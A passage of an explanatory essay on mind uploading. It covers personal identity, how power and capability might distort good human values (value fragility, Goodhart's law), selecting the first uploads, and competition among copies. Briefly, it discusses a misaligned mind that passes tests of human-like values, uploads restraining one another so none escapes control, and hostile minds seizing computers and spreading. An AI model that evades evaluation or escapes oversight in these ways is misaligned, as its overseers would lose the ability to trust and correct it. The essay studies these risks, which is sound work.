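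Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person could survive having their whole mind rebuilt, provided this happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. On that view, a person can survive enhancement fairly easily, but their survival doesn't guarantee that their values survive too.

### Slow and fast replacement

Many people who think scanning would kill them are more comfortable with gradual replacement. Chalmers gives an argument in its favour. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a patient's brain each month for 100 months. The patient is surely the same person after one month, and each later replacement is just as small, so the patient is the same person at the end. Anyone who denies this would have to say that replacing a particular 1% was fatal, or that the patient died gradually without anyone noticing.

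Surgeons could then do the same thing in hours, minutes or seconds. There is no obvious speed at which the person would no longer survive, so they might also survive having the whole brain replaced at once. Chalmers finds this argument suggestive but not decisive.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of replacement makes no difference to whether the person survives. They assume that slow replacement and scanning both work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. If slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement does not, survival must change somewhere between the two speeds. It could do so in two ways, both of which Wiley and Koene find absurd. There could be a sharp cutoff, so that a patient would live at one speed and die at a very slightly higher one.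 Or survival could be a matter of degree, so that one artificial brain might be 80% the original person while an identical brain was only 30%.

So-called slow replacement would also be very fast by most standards. The machines would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, or about 270 a second to finish in ten years.

Wiley and Koene make a parallel argument about distance, to connect instant replacement in the skull with a copy built across the room. Joseph Corabi and Schneider had objected that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement also involves jumps. An artificial neuron cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so each function moves by perhaps 10 to 100 microns. Over 86 billion neurons, that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. The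 total makes the movement seem larger than it is, because no single function moves further than the width of a hair. But the jumps show that a person who accepts gradual replacement cannot object to discontinuous movement as such.

Wiley and Koene's reasoning resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, which seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. They reply that everyone agrees a single grain is not a heap, but people disagree about whether scanning differs from slow replacement.

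The weak point is the assumption that identical products must have the same status. A forgery that matched a painting atom for atom would still be a forgery, because it would have a different history. The products of gradual replacement and scanning also have different histories. In gradual replacement, every new neuron works alongside old ones, and a working Ruth exists at every moment. After a destructive scan, she exists only as stored data until somebody runs the upload. Chalmers thinks the absence of intermediate stages is the best reason to reject instant uploading while accepting the gradual kind.

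Wiley and Koene would answer that no measurement of the finished brain could detect this difference, so the simpler theory leaves it out. But no such measurement could show that Ruth had survived, either. Applied consistently, their appeal to simplicity counts against any deep fact about identity, and so supports Parfit's view.

Even if Wiley and Koene's argument succeeds, it shows only that the person survives both scanning and gradual replacement or survives neither. Someone certain that scanning is death could conclude that gradual replacement is death as well. Wiley and Koene prefer the view that the person survives both. They compare a mind to a book, which remains the same book however many copies exist, and they suggest that when two copies of a person run, the original has branched into two equal successors.

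Chalmers calls replacing neurons gradually the safest method of uploading and says he would happily choose it, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. Nobody can replace neurons gradually, so the first people to upload themselves will probably have to use a destructive scan, the method where survival is most in doubt.

### When people say that someone has changed

Psychologists have studied when ordinary people think somebody has become a different person. In the first of five experiments in *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version, Jim thinks and acts as before. In each of the others, he loses his memories, his conscience, all his desires, or the ability to recognise objects. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that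 the recipient "is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

On a scale where 4 was neutral, the average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Even when he had lost all moral feeling, participants disagreed only mildly on average.

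The pattern held in different stories. In the second experiment, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. On average, they rated the change at 61% for moral traits, 52% for other personality traits and 39% for memories. Losing empathy for suffering scored 64%, while forgetting years of commuting scored 22%. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years apart. They rated the change to the friend's true self at 62% for moral changes and 36% for changes in memory. FORRT's replication database entry *The essential moral self* lists a successful repetition of the research in 2025. Heiphetz (2018) found that children aged 8 to 10 also tie identity to widely shared moral beliefs, such as the belief that hitting people is wrong. One explanation is that people expect a change in these beliefs to affect a person's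 friendships.

These were imaginary cases, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015) also studied real ones. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups for families of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and ALS mainly affects movement. Relatives described the patient's symptoms, rated how much each trait on a long list had changed, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

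Relatives rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so overall severity does not explain the difference. In a statistical model that separated the symptoms, a change of one standard deviation in moral traits was associated with a change of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity. Loss of language had a small effect of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

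The same relatives rated both the patients' morals and their identity, so relatives who felt estranged from a patient may have judged that patient's morals more harshly. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised another objection in 2018, that people use phrases like "a different person" loosely. For example, a woman who says her husband is not the man she married still believes he is the same individual.

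These experiments therefore show little about whether Ruth would literally survive, but they give a good idea of what her family would miss. Her family would probably find an upload with patchy memories and her usual kindness more like Ruth than one that remembered everything and cared about nobody. By the same standard, most people would say Drifted Ruth had become somebody else.

Such judgements also depend on the values of the person judging. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of several studies, reports that moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupt identity more than memory loss does, but that the effect shrinks or disappears in people with more psychopathic traits. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports, people tend to see changes they approve of as expressions of someone's true self. A vegetarian might think that Learned Ruth had become who she really was,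 while a cattle farmer might think she was no longer the same person.

### What people who preserve brains expect

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, have unusual reason to think about these questions. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 of them, and 22 replied. On average, the respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation could ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

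The 22 respondents to the questionnaire were also asked whether the best possible emulation would count as revival for themselves, or for someone they knew who had signed up. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking it would be revival and would allow their experience to continue. Five (23%) leaned the other way, and one was unsure.

These respondents view copying much more favourably than philosophers do, but the sample is tiny and far from neutral. The organisers found them through a biostasis conference and their own contacts, and several of the report's authors run or work for preservation organisations. The question also combined identity with consciousness, so a person who answered no might have doubted either. An earlier survey of cryonicists more generally found that about half thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter.

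One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset to find itself running on a computer. Neither reaction would show whether the original had survived, because an accurate copy keeps the original's opinions.

This disagreement will affect whose values pass into uploads. People who think uploading is death will mostly refuse it, however good the technology becomes, so the first uploads will come disproportionately from people who identify more with their minds than with their bodies, or who care more about what their successors will do than about surviving themselves.

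## Whether good human motives stay good in a far more capable mind

Suppose an upload of Ruth is accurate, conscious and, by any account of identity, still Ruth. Engineers then make her far more capable than any human. She still has the motives that made her a good nurse, but nobody has seen what such motives lead to in a mind with that much power.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes augmentation as taking a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Engineers then don't need a complete list of human values, which nobody could write.

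The argument for augmentation has three premises:

1. The person's motives are good enough to begin with.
2. The increase in ability leaves those motives alone.
3. Motives that work well at human scale also work well at a vastly larger scale.

Drugs, electrodes and faulty update rules can change what a person cares about, and small changes can add up, so the second premise is already in doubt. But augmentation could go wrong even if engineers solved all those problems.

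### Value is fragile

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He worries that losing a single part of human values could make the rest worthless, though he doesn't mind a strange future full of beings he could never understand.

A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of helping a friend, but did not care whether the friend existed, might settle for a permanent, pleasant delusion. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make wonderful discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice that it lacks such a value and adopt it. He thinks most possible minds would explore only until they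 found a good option and then repeat it, because human boredom is an accident of evolution.

These examples support augmentation, because each of these minds lacks something that Ruth has and that an accurate upload of her would also have. But Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky sometimes claims more broadly that almost any small change to a precise description of happiness would quickly destroy the value of the result. This broader claim is a problem for augmentation, because Ruth's values differ a little from everybody else's.

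### Goodhart's law and a worked example

The usual argument for the broader claim relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of minds that are part of the world they act on, describes several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is merely imperfect. A basketball team that picked players by height alone would get fairly good players, but not the best ones. In extremal Goodhart, optimizing hard leads to unfamiliar situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal at all.

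Suppose two people, A and B, have ten units of resources to divide between safety (x) and freedom (y). Both want more of each. A scores the result as x times y, so a world with no freedom is worthless to A however safe it is. B scores it as 2x + y. Since y is 10 − x, B's score is

2x + (10 − x) = 10 + x

and B will always put as much into safety as possible. If laws and limited means keep x between 4 and 6, B chooses 6. The table shows what happens as the upper limit rises.

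| Most that B can put into safety | A's score (best possible: 25) | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 16 |
| 7 | 21 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 (no limit) | 0 | 20 |

Within the original limits, A would hardly care whether A or B was in charge. Someone who watched B govern for years might reasonably conclude that B shared A's values. Without the limits, B gains four points while A loses everything.

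The danger is much smaller the other way round. If A were in charge without limits, A would choose five units of each, because A's values favour a balance, and B would still score 15 out of a possible 20. So the harm depends on the kind of values the powerful person has, as well as on how far they differ from other people's.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about minds like B, which care about everything humans care about but trade those things off differently. The result covers all outcomes in which no good thing can be increased without reducing another. Some mind of this kind would like best whichever of these outcomes humans like least. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong balance between the two, it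 might serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, suggests that the good things could be the interests of individual people. A mind that cared about everybody, but more about some than others, might then leave some people with nothing. Ruth cares about everybody, but more about her sons. On a nurse's salary, she buys them good shoes, and her patients lose nothing. If she controlled a continent's economy, the same preference could leave other people's children much worse off.

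The theorem shows that such minds are possible, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues also prove that a disastrous mind could pass any test that checks whether its values are close to human ones in almost every situation, but their proof relies on a mind with a narrow passion for the worst possible world. They concede that such a mind is unnatural, and an upload of a nurse would be very unlikely to have that passion. Different views about how to balance safety and freedom are common.

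Small differences in values would do little harm if they were small for every possible outcome. Suppose A's and B's scores for any outcome never differed by more than ε. Compared with A, B might overrate its own favourite outcome by ε and underrate A's favourite by ε, so B's choice could be at most 2ε worse than A's favourite by A's scores. But people can compare their values only in situations they have met or can imagine, and a far more capable mind would have options that nobody has met or imagined.

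### Carlsmith's even deeper atheism

Carlsmith applies this reasoning to humans in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. He uses "atheism" to mean refusing to trust that anything beyond one's control, whether God, nature or other minds, will make the future go well. Yudkowsky doesn't trust AI with the future but has some trust in human hearts. Carlsmith asks what justifies this exception, because if slightly wrong values in an AI are enough to ruin the future, the same should be true of slightly wrong values in a human.

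Human values differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures that Yudkowsky considers almost worthless, such as endlessly repeating a perfect experience or living in a machine that only simulated friends and achievements. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most things in everyday life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

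Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a route through the middle of the network, so a passenger there can take any of them, but they end in towns on opposite sides of the map. Alexander thinks moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people designed them to fit those cases. Even for Ruth alone, unfamiliar cases are a problem. Her kindness developed on hospital wards, and there may be no fact yet about what it implies she should do with a galaxy.

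One reply is that humans, unlike AI, share the same kind of brain and similar upbringings. Carlsmith accepts this but says nobody has shown that it is enough. He makes the same point about reflection. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first artificial minds to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts, but human minds are like that too. Yudkowsky adds that people can correct false beliefs when predictions based on them fail, but bad goals are not corrected in the same way, which is equally true of human goals.

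Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each person should trust neither other people nor their own future self with great power. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might change their values slightly, so they would have to become dictator immediately. Even Learned Ruth, who came to care about animals, could be a disaster by this standard. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. But he has shown that anyone who would trust an augmented human and not an AI needs a reason besides fragility, which counts against both.

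### Ways out

People might come to agree if they all reflected for long enough. Ruth's differences from other people would then matter much less, since she would eventually outgrow them. Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on substantial agreement after reflection. Carlsmith calls the idea that people would agree in this way a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even a small remaining disagreement could be serious if values are as fragile as Yudkowsky fears.

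A limited share of the universe might also satisfy most people. One commenter on the essay imagines a world where everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Their values have nothing in common, yet they would all support building a machine that fed everyone. Similarly, if B were content with 80% of its best possible score, it would stop at 16 points and A would get 24. But some human wants have no obvious limit. Ruth would soon have enough for herself and her sons, but she might never run out of pain to relieve. Carlsmith also points out that if limited wants solve the problem for humans, engineers could try giving them to AI.

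Cross and colleagues suggest building minds that deliberately hold back. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from its best few options instead of always taking the best one. If B picked at random from the better half of its options, A would score 16.7 on average, and B would still average 17.5. If B picked from the best tenth, A's average would fall to 4.7. This protects A only if B gives up a fair amount of its own score, and an augmented person would have to keep choosing to do so.

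The most promising reply for augmentation is that people care about what others want. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that two people's values need not come apart at the extremes if one person's values include the other's getting what they want. Suppose B adds w times A's score to its own. B then wants to maximise

10 + x + w × x(10 − x)

If w is 0.1 or less, B's concern for A is too weak to make a difference, so B still puts everything into safety and A gets nothing. Above that, B's best choice is x = 5 + 1/(2w). With w at 0.2, B chooses 7.5 and A scores 18.75. With w at 0.5, B chooses 6, as it did under the original limits, and A scores 24. A moderate concern for A therefore prevents the disaster.

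Ruth probably has enough of this concern, since respecting patients' wishes is a large part of good nursing. But she would have to keep it after becoming much cleverer than her patients. People who know far more than those in their care often start giving them what is good for them instead of what they want.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose theirs on everyone else. The limits that kept B between 4 and 6 were of this kind. Carlsmith warns that dividing power is not enough. If several machines shared the universe and each wanted a different kind of office supply, humans would be no better off than with one. Somebody with decent values must have enough power to protect those values. For augmentation, this favours enhancing many people from different backgrounds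 at about the same time, so that none gets far ahead.

### Doubts about fragility

Values may also break less easily than the argument implies. Katja Grace compares them to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so one could call faces fragile, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Carlsmith cites her point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. A person who grows up among humans, with a human brain, is unlikely to lack boredom altogether.

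Pushing hard on an imperfect measure can still serve the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on how often the measure is very badly wrong. Suppose a measure equals the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of the same width, about half of any very high score reflects the true goal, so pushing harder still helps. If enormous errors are much more common than enormous successes, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and pushing harder achieves nothing. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, pushing harder does damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines these different strengths. Nobody knows which case applies to human values, because nobody has data on extreme outcomes.

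*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives conditions under which leaving anything out of a machine's objective leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this depends on how far the neglected things can fall. In his example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the last, and a ruler cares only about happiness. If the world starts with three units of each, the ruler raises happiness to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero, so the total drops from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with two units of each, the same policy raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. So a powerful ruler who cares about only one thing can improve the world if it starts out bad enough.

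These are good reasons to doubt that every small difference is fatal. They aren't enough to establish the third premise, because augmentation depends on good motives working at a vast scale, and these reasons show only that they might.

### What everyday life shows

Two commenters on Carlsmith's essay disagreed about whether ordinary human life is evidence against fragility. The first argued that if adding powerful beings with different values made everyone else worse off, population growth would be bad for existing people. Yet few people, the commenter argued, would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of power.

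The second commenter replied that differences in values matter least in everyday life. Hardly anybody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about one another to some extent for their own sake. The commenter estimated that about 1% of people do not, and argued that they already do a lot of damage and that a world where 90% of people were like them would be horrifying.

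The first commenter thought this gave kindness too much credit, because people give little to charity and most of them trade fairly and obey the law out of self-interest. A world of completely selfish people might lose its charitable donations, which the commenter put at 3% of GDP, but bakers would still make bread to earn a living.

The first commenter is probably right that self-interest explains a lot of decent behaviour, but this weakens the case for augmentation. A baker treats customers well partly because he needs their money and fears the police. A mind that could make anything it wanted and couldn't be arrested would have neither reason. Only the part of its decency that came from caring about people would remain. Everyday life doesn't show how large that part is, because most people who behave well among equals have never had the chance to behave badly without consequences.

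### Whether power corrupts

Experiments on power bear on the first premise, that the person is good enough to begin with. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported two studies in which volunteers led small groups and decided how to divide real money. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, those who had scored as more honest beforehand did so less at first, but power affected them too as the experiment went on.

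Other results are more encouraging. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their view of themselves, but not if it mattered a lot. Some of the research is also unreliable. A well-known 2006 paper reported that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view, but Charles Ebersole and colleagues did not find the effect when they repeated one of its experiments in 2016 with a much larger sample.

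The evidence therefore suggests that power makes some people behave worse, and that good character helps, though perhaps not for long. Bendahan's second study suggests that power changes people as well as revealing what they were already like. If so, choosing the right person is not enough. All these experiments were short and involved small sums, and the leaders went back to being ordinary people afterwards, whereas Ruth would not.

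One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks morality depends on people knowing they are weak and might need mercy themselves. A mind that could not fall ill, grow old or lose a fight would no longer have that reason for restraint. Another would not trust even their present self with unlimited power, and does not know how to think well about values without equals who can argue back. An upload far more capable than everyone else would have no such equals.

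### Choosing the first people

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a procedure for choosing the first person to upload, which they compare to deciding what sort of god humanity would like to have. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is happy, friendly, compassionate and averse to conflict. From a standard list of ten human values, they favor concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, and little interest in power or tradition. They exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They also exclude the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

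The search would begin with worldwide advertisements. Applicants would complete a deliberately long and tedious set of tests, to put off those who were not serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project's resources allowed, much as NASA spent a year training its early astronauts. This would let the researchers watch how the candidates behaved and give the candidates time to change their minds.

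Living with the candidates is the best part of this plan, because kindness is much harder to fake for a year than on a questionnaire. But like the tests for uploads, it cannot show how somebody would behave unwatched or with far more power. The criteria also favour some human values over others. A devout person who cared deeply about tradition would do badly, and might reasonably ask what right the researchers had to exclude people like them.

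Because of Goodhart's law, researchers should use the tests to rule out bad candidates rather than to pick the highest scorer. Suppose a million people apply and the honest applicants' scores for benevolence follow a bell curve, but 100 applicants are skilled liars who can score five standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one honest person in a million would score that high, so the top scorer would almost certainly be a liar. If the researchers instead drew a name at random from everyone more than two standard deviations above the average, the pool would contain about 22,750 honest people and 100 liars, and the chance of picking a liar would be about 0.4%.

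Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several people from different cultures at once, ideally a team of AI safety researchers who could restrain any member who went wrong. This is sensible because each upload would still have equals. But choosing safety researchers is hard to reconcile with excluding the research team, because the people with the right expertise may well be working on the project. The uploads would also need to gain ability at about the same rate, or the fastest could soon escape the others' control.

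There may be no such procedure. Feygin and colleagues expect that a fairly uniform group will probably do the first uploading, and the earliest volunteers will be people who can get access to the technology and do not believe the scan will kill them, qualities that have little to do with kindness. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay would bet that some people could be trusted with absolute power, but that nobody could have identified them in advance. If that is right, it would be safer to give many people small increases in ability, and to let each of them go further only while others could still stop them.

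## Whether competition would reshape the values afterwards

Choosing the first people carefully would determine only the values the posthuman world started with. If some uploads then made more copies of themselves than others did, their values would become more common, even if no individual changed their mind and nobody wanted that result.

### How copying changes a population

Suppose 1% of uploads belong to a type that makes 10% more copies per round than the rest. The ratio of this fast type to everyone else starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after n rounds it is

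1.1ⁿ / 99

The fast type makes up 99% of the population when this ratio reaches 99. That requires 1.1ⁿ = 9,801, so

n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96

| Rounds | Fast type's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

An advantage of only 1% per round would have the same effect in about 920 rounds. Copying shortens the rounds because a copied adult can start work immediately, while a child takes decades to grow up. If a round took a month, 96 rounds would take eight years, compared with 2,400 years for 96 human generations of 25 years each.

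Editing speeds this up further, because engineers can try a change on thousands of copies and use the best copy as the template for the next round. They would select for performance, and any change in values that came with better performance would spread too.

The example assumes that copies inherit whatever makes their type copy faster, that the advantage lasts, and that nobody stops them. Real advantages often shrink as a type becomes common, for instance because there is only so much work for contract lawyers.

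### Hard-working copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explains how ordinary hiring could drive this process. He imagines a contract lawyer who has uploaded herself. Someone offers to pay for a computer to run a copy of her, as a loan that the copy would repay from its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If she will accept lower wages than other lawyers, she can keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest she will accept. By then many of the other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

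The same could happen to nurses. Suppose an upload costs $50 a day to run. Ruth wants evenings with her sons, so she would agree to be copied only if the copy could earn $150 a day. Nell, who loves nursing and has no family, would agree at $60. Nell's copies would keep entering the market until the wage fell to $60, and Ruth's couldn't find work on terms she would accept. Nearly every nurse would then have Nell's values, even though Ruth's hadn't changed.

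Hanson expects the winners to value life even when it is hard or short. Some people would hate to make a copy that would probably run out of money and lose its computer. Others would regard this as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, and he expects selection to favour them. He thinks the wish to have children may be the hardest value to change, though children would be a poor investment compared with copies of trained adults. Lenders could speed up this selection by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values. Someone might use torture or the equivalent of drugs to alter a copy's values, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. Hanson does not recommend this, and suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

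Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a family of copies the highest long-term return. An upload that made copies just because it liked company would end up with many copies but little wealth, and would lose out in the long run. Some leisure would survive if rest made the copies work better, but pleasures that added nothing to productivity would disappear.

In his later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of computer hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs. Copies of the thousand most productive people would earn most of the pay, and might work twelve hours a day. Most uploads at any time would be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. Successful uploads would tend to be married, religious, conscientious and agreeable. They would also grow less flexible with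 experience, so younger versions would replace them within a few subjective centuries.

These are recognisably human values, and replacing old workers with younger versions would limit how far the values drift. But they would be the values of a small and unusual group. In a 2016 Econlib critique of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that selection would favour the most robot-like humans. Another Econlib post supports the prediction about wages. According to the post, Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence has been a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

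A bigger problem with Hanson's forecast is that *The Age of Em* assumes other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. AI progress has already overtaken that assumption. Employers with access to capable AI would have little reason to hire uploads, especially while each upload needs thousands of chips. Nell's copies would then struggle to find work too, unless governments held AI back or customers insisted on human minds.

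### Losing play, love and consciousness

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways competition could produce a rich, technologically advanced civilisation that contains nothing of value.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads keep working but stop enjoying anything for its own sake. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped human ancestors to survive and reproduce. If endless repetitive work becomes a better strategy, minds that take time off to dance will gradually be outcompeted by minds that don't. Bostrom argues that wit and art may not survive even as ways of showing off. Only a capable mind can produce them, but future minds may have more efficient ways to prove their ability, such as letting a trusted third party inspect them.

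In the other scenario, uploads hand over their mental work to specialised software. An upload might first buy arithmetic from a module that does it better, then language, and eventually decisions about its own life. Uploads that preferred to think for themselves would be less efficient, like people who knit their own jumpers. If the modules are not conscious, and no upload keeps enough of its own mind to be conscious either, experience gradually disappears while economic activity continues. Bostrom allows that roughly human-sized minds might turn out to be the most efficient, but he sees no strong reason to expect it.

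The disappearance of consciousness is the more disturbing possibility, because each purchase would look reasonable and customers would report no problem. It also depends on the modules being unconscious, which a functionalist might dispute if they did everything a mind does. The loss of play doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, only on play always using more resources than it brings in. That is doubtful for minds like today's, which get bored and work badly without rest, but engineers could try to remove the boredom.

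### Copies willing to die for their group

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Superorganisms gain their advantage from deleting copies freely, which copies that wanted to live would resist. People do their best work for only part of the day. A superorganism could save a worker's state at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a person works eight hours a day at 60% of their best pace, they do the equivalent of 4.8 hours of peak work, whereas fresh copies could do 24, or five times as much. Shulman estimates only that the gain could be severalfold. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the others.

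An upload's willingness to die need not be strange. A soldier who would give her life for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies carried on her commitments. People who agree with Parfit that psychological connection is what matters might see a copy's deletion as similar to losing a day's memories. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to make them care about one another.

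War would strengthen the competitive pressure. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and might regard the loss as routine.

Unlike the other forecasts, this one involves very little value drift. A superorganism could keep its values from ever changing by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state, as in Locked Ruth but on a much larger scale. Competition could therefore preserve one person's values while eliminating almost everyone else's.

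Hanson is sceptical in *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he points out that organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales, such as a brain or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. Constantly restarting from one version throws that learning away. He also thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits, since an upload could agree before being copied that the copy will end when it can no longer pay its way. A commenter on the post adds that sharing values is not enough, because copies that all believed the individual comes first would still refuse to die for the group.

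Hanson's objections make a single world-spanning superorganism less likely. They do less to address worries about deletion, because his contracts also favour people who accept being deleted.

### Rivals that were never human

The forecasts so far mostly concern competition among uploads. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, thinks uploads would have to compete with machine minds designed for life in computers and would do badly. He compares an upload to somebody plodding along in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

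The suit is the simulated body and surroundings that a human mind needs to stay sane. Moravec estimates that a brain takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, but a body and environment might take a thousand times as much. An AI could do without most of this simulation. An upload would also have to translate everything it dealt with into familiar objects, such as treasure chests for data and coins for accounts.

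To save money, uploads might first drop the simulated body, keeping only the sights and smells they noticed. They would still be slower than the AIs, so they might buy programs from the AIs to replace their own mental processes piece by piece. Moravec concludes that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human." He allows that a few uploads might earn a living from human-flavoured art.

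Moravec's scenario fits the present state of AI much better than Hanson's does. But a mind can stop being human in Moravec's sense without losing its values. Ruth could give up her simulated feet and still love her sons. The danger comes with later purchases that replace the processes producing that love with something cheaper. Each purchase changes the buyer, as Gandhi's pills changed him. Moravec also assumes that uploads must earn a living, but anyone with enough savings would not have to.

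### Stolen computers

Uploads could also spread by theft. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an attacker who seizes the computer an upload is running on and replaces the upload with a copy loyal to the attacker. An attacker with enough stolen personal information might make the copy impersonate the victim. A flaw in widely used software could expose a huge number of uploads at once. If a hostile mind doubled the number of computers it controlled every hour, it would go from one to more than a million in 20 hours.

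Selection of this kind favors willingness to steal and skill at it, not hard work or anything else that customers want. Hanson thinks the fear of theft might make uploads paranoid about security. Some might keep their brains inside physical skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour publishing emulation software openly. They think openness would make the technology safer if computers can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable.

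### Would these lives be bad?

Hanson accepts that values would change but denies that the result would be a disaster. He argues that low wages would not mean hunger, sickness or pain, because uploads could spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds. An upload who chose to have many poor copies instead of one rich one would be like parents who give up money and free time to have children. He says most uploads would think it good to be an upload.

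This reply has some force, since most humans before the industrial era were poor and plenty of them were surely glad to be alive. But selection would favour minds that approve of their situation whether or not it is good, so their approval is weak evidence that it is. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, leaves open whether constantly working emulations would be happy. Selection for people who like work would make happiness more likely, and so would the absence of injuries. It is less clear whether happiness makes anyone work harder, and if it doesn't, competition would not protect it. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts that copies would accept being ended, and sees this as a huge potential source of conflict.

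Even if Hanson is right about happiness, his reply does not show that the values of the first people to upload would survive. A world of cheerful Nells might be good, but Ruth's wish for evenings with her sons would have no influence on it.

### Limiting copies

A limit on copying would remove the advantage. In the worked example, the fast type makes 110 copies for every 100 that others make. A tax that reduced those 110 copies to 100 would cancel its lead, so the limit would not have to be harsh.

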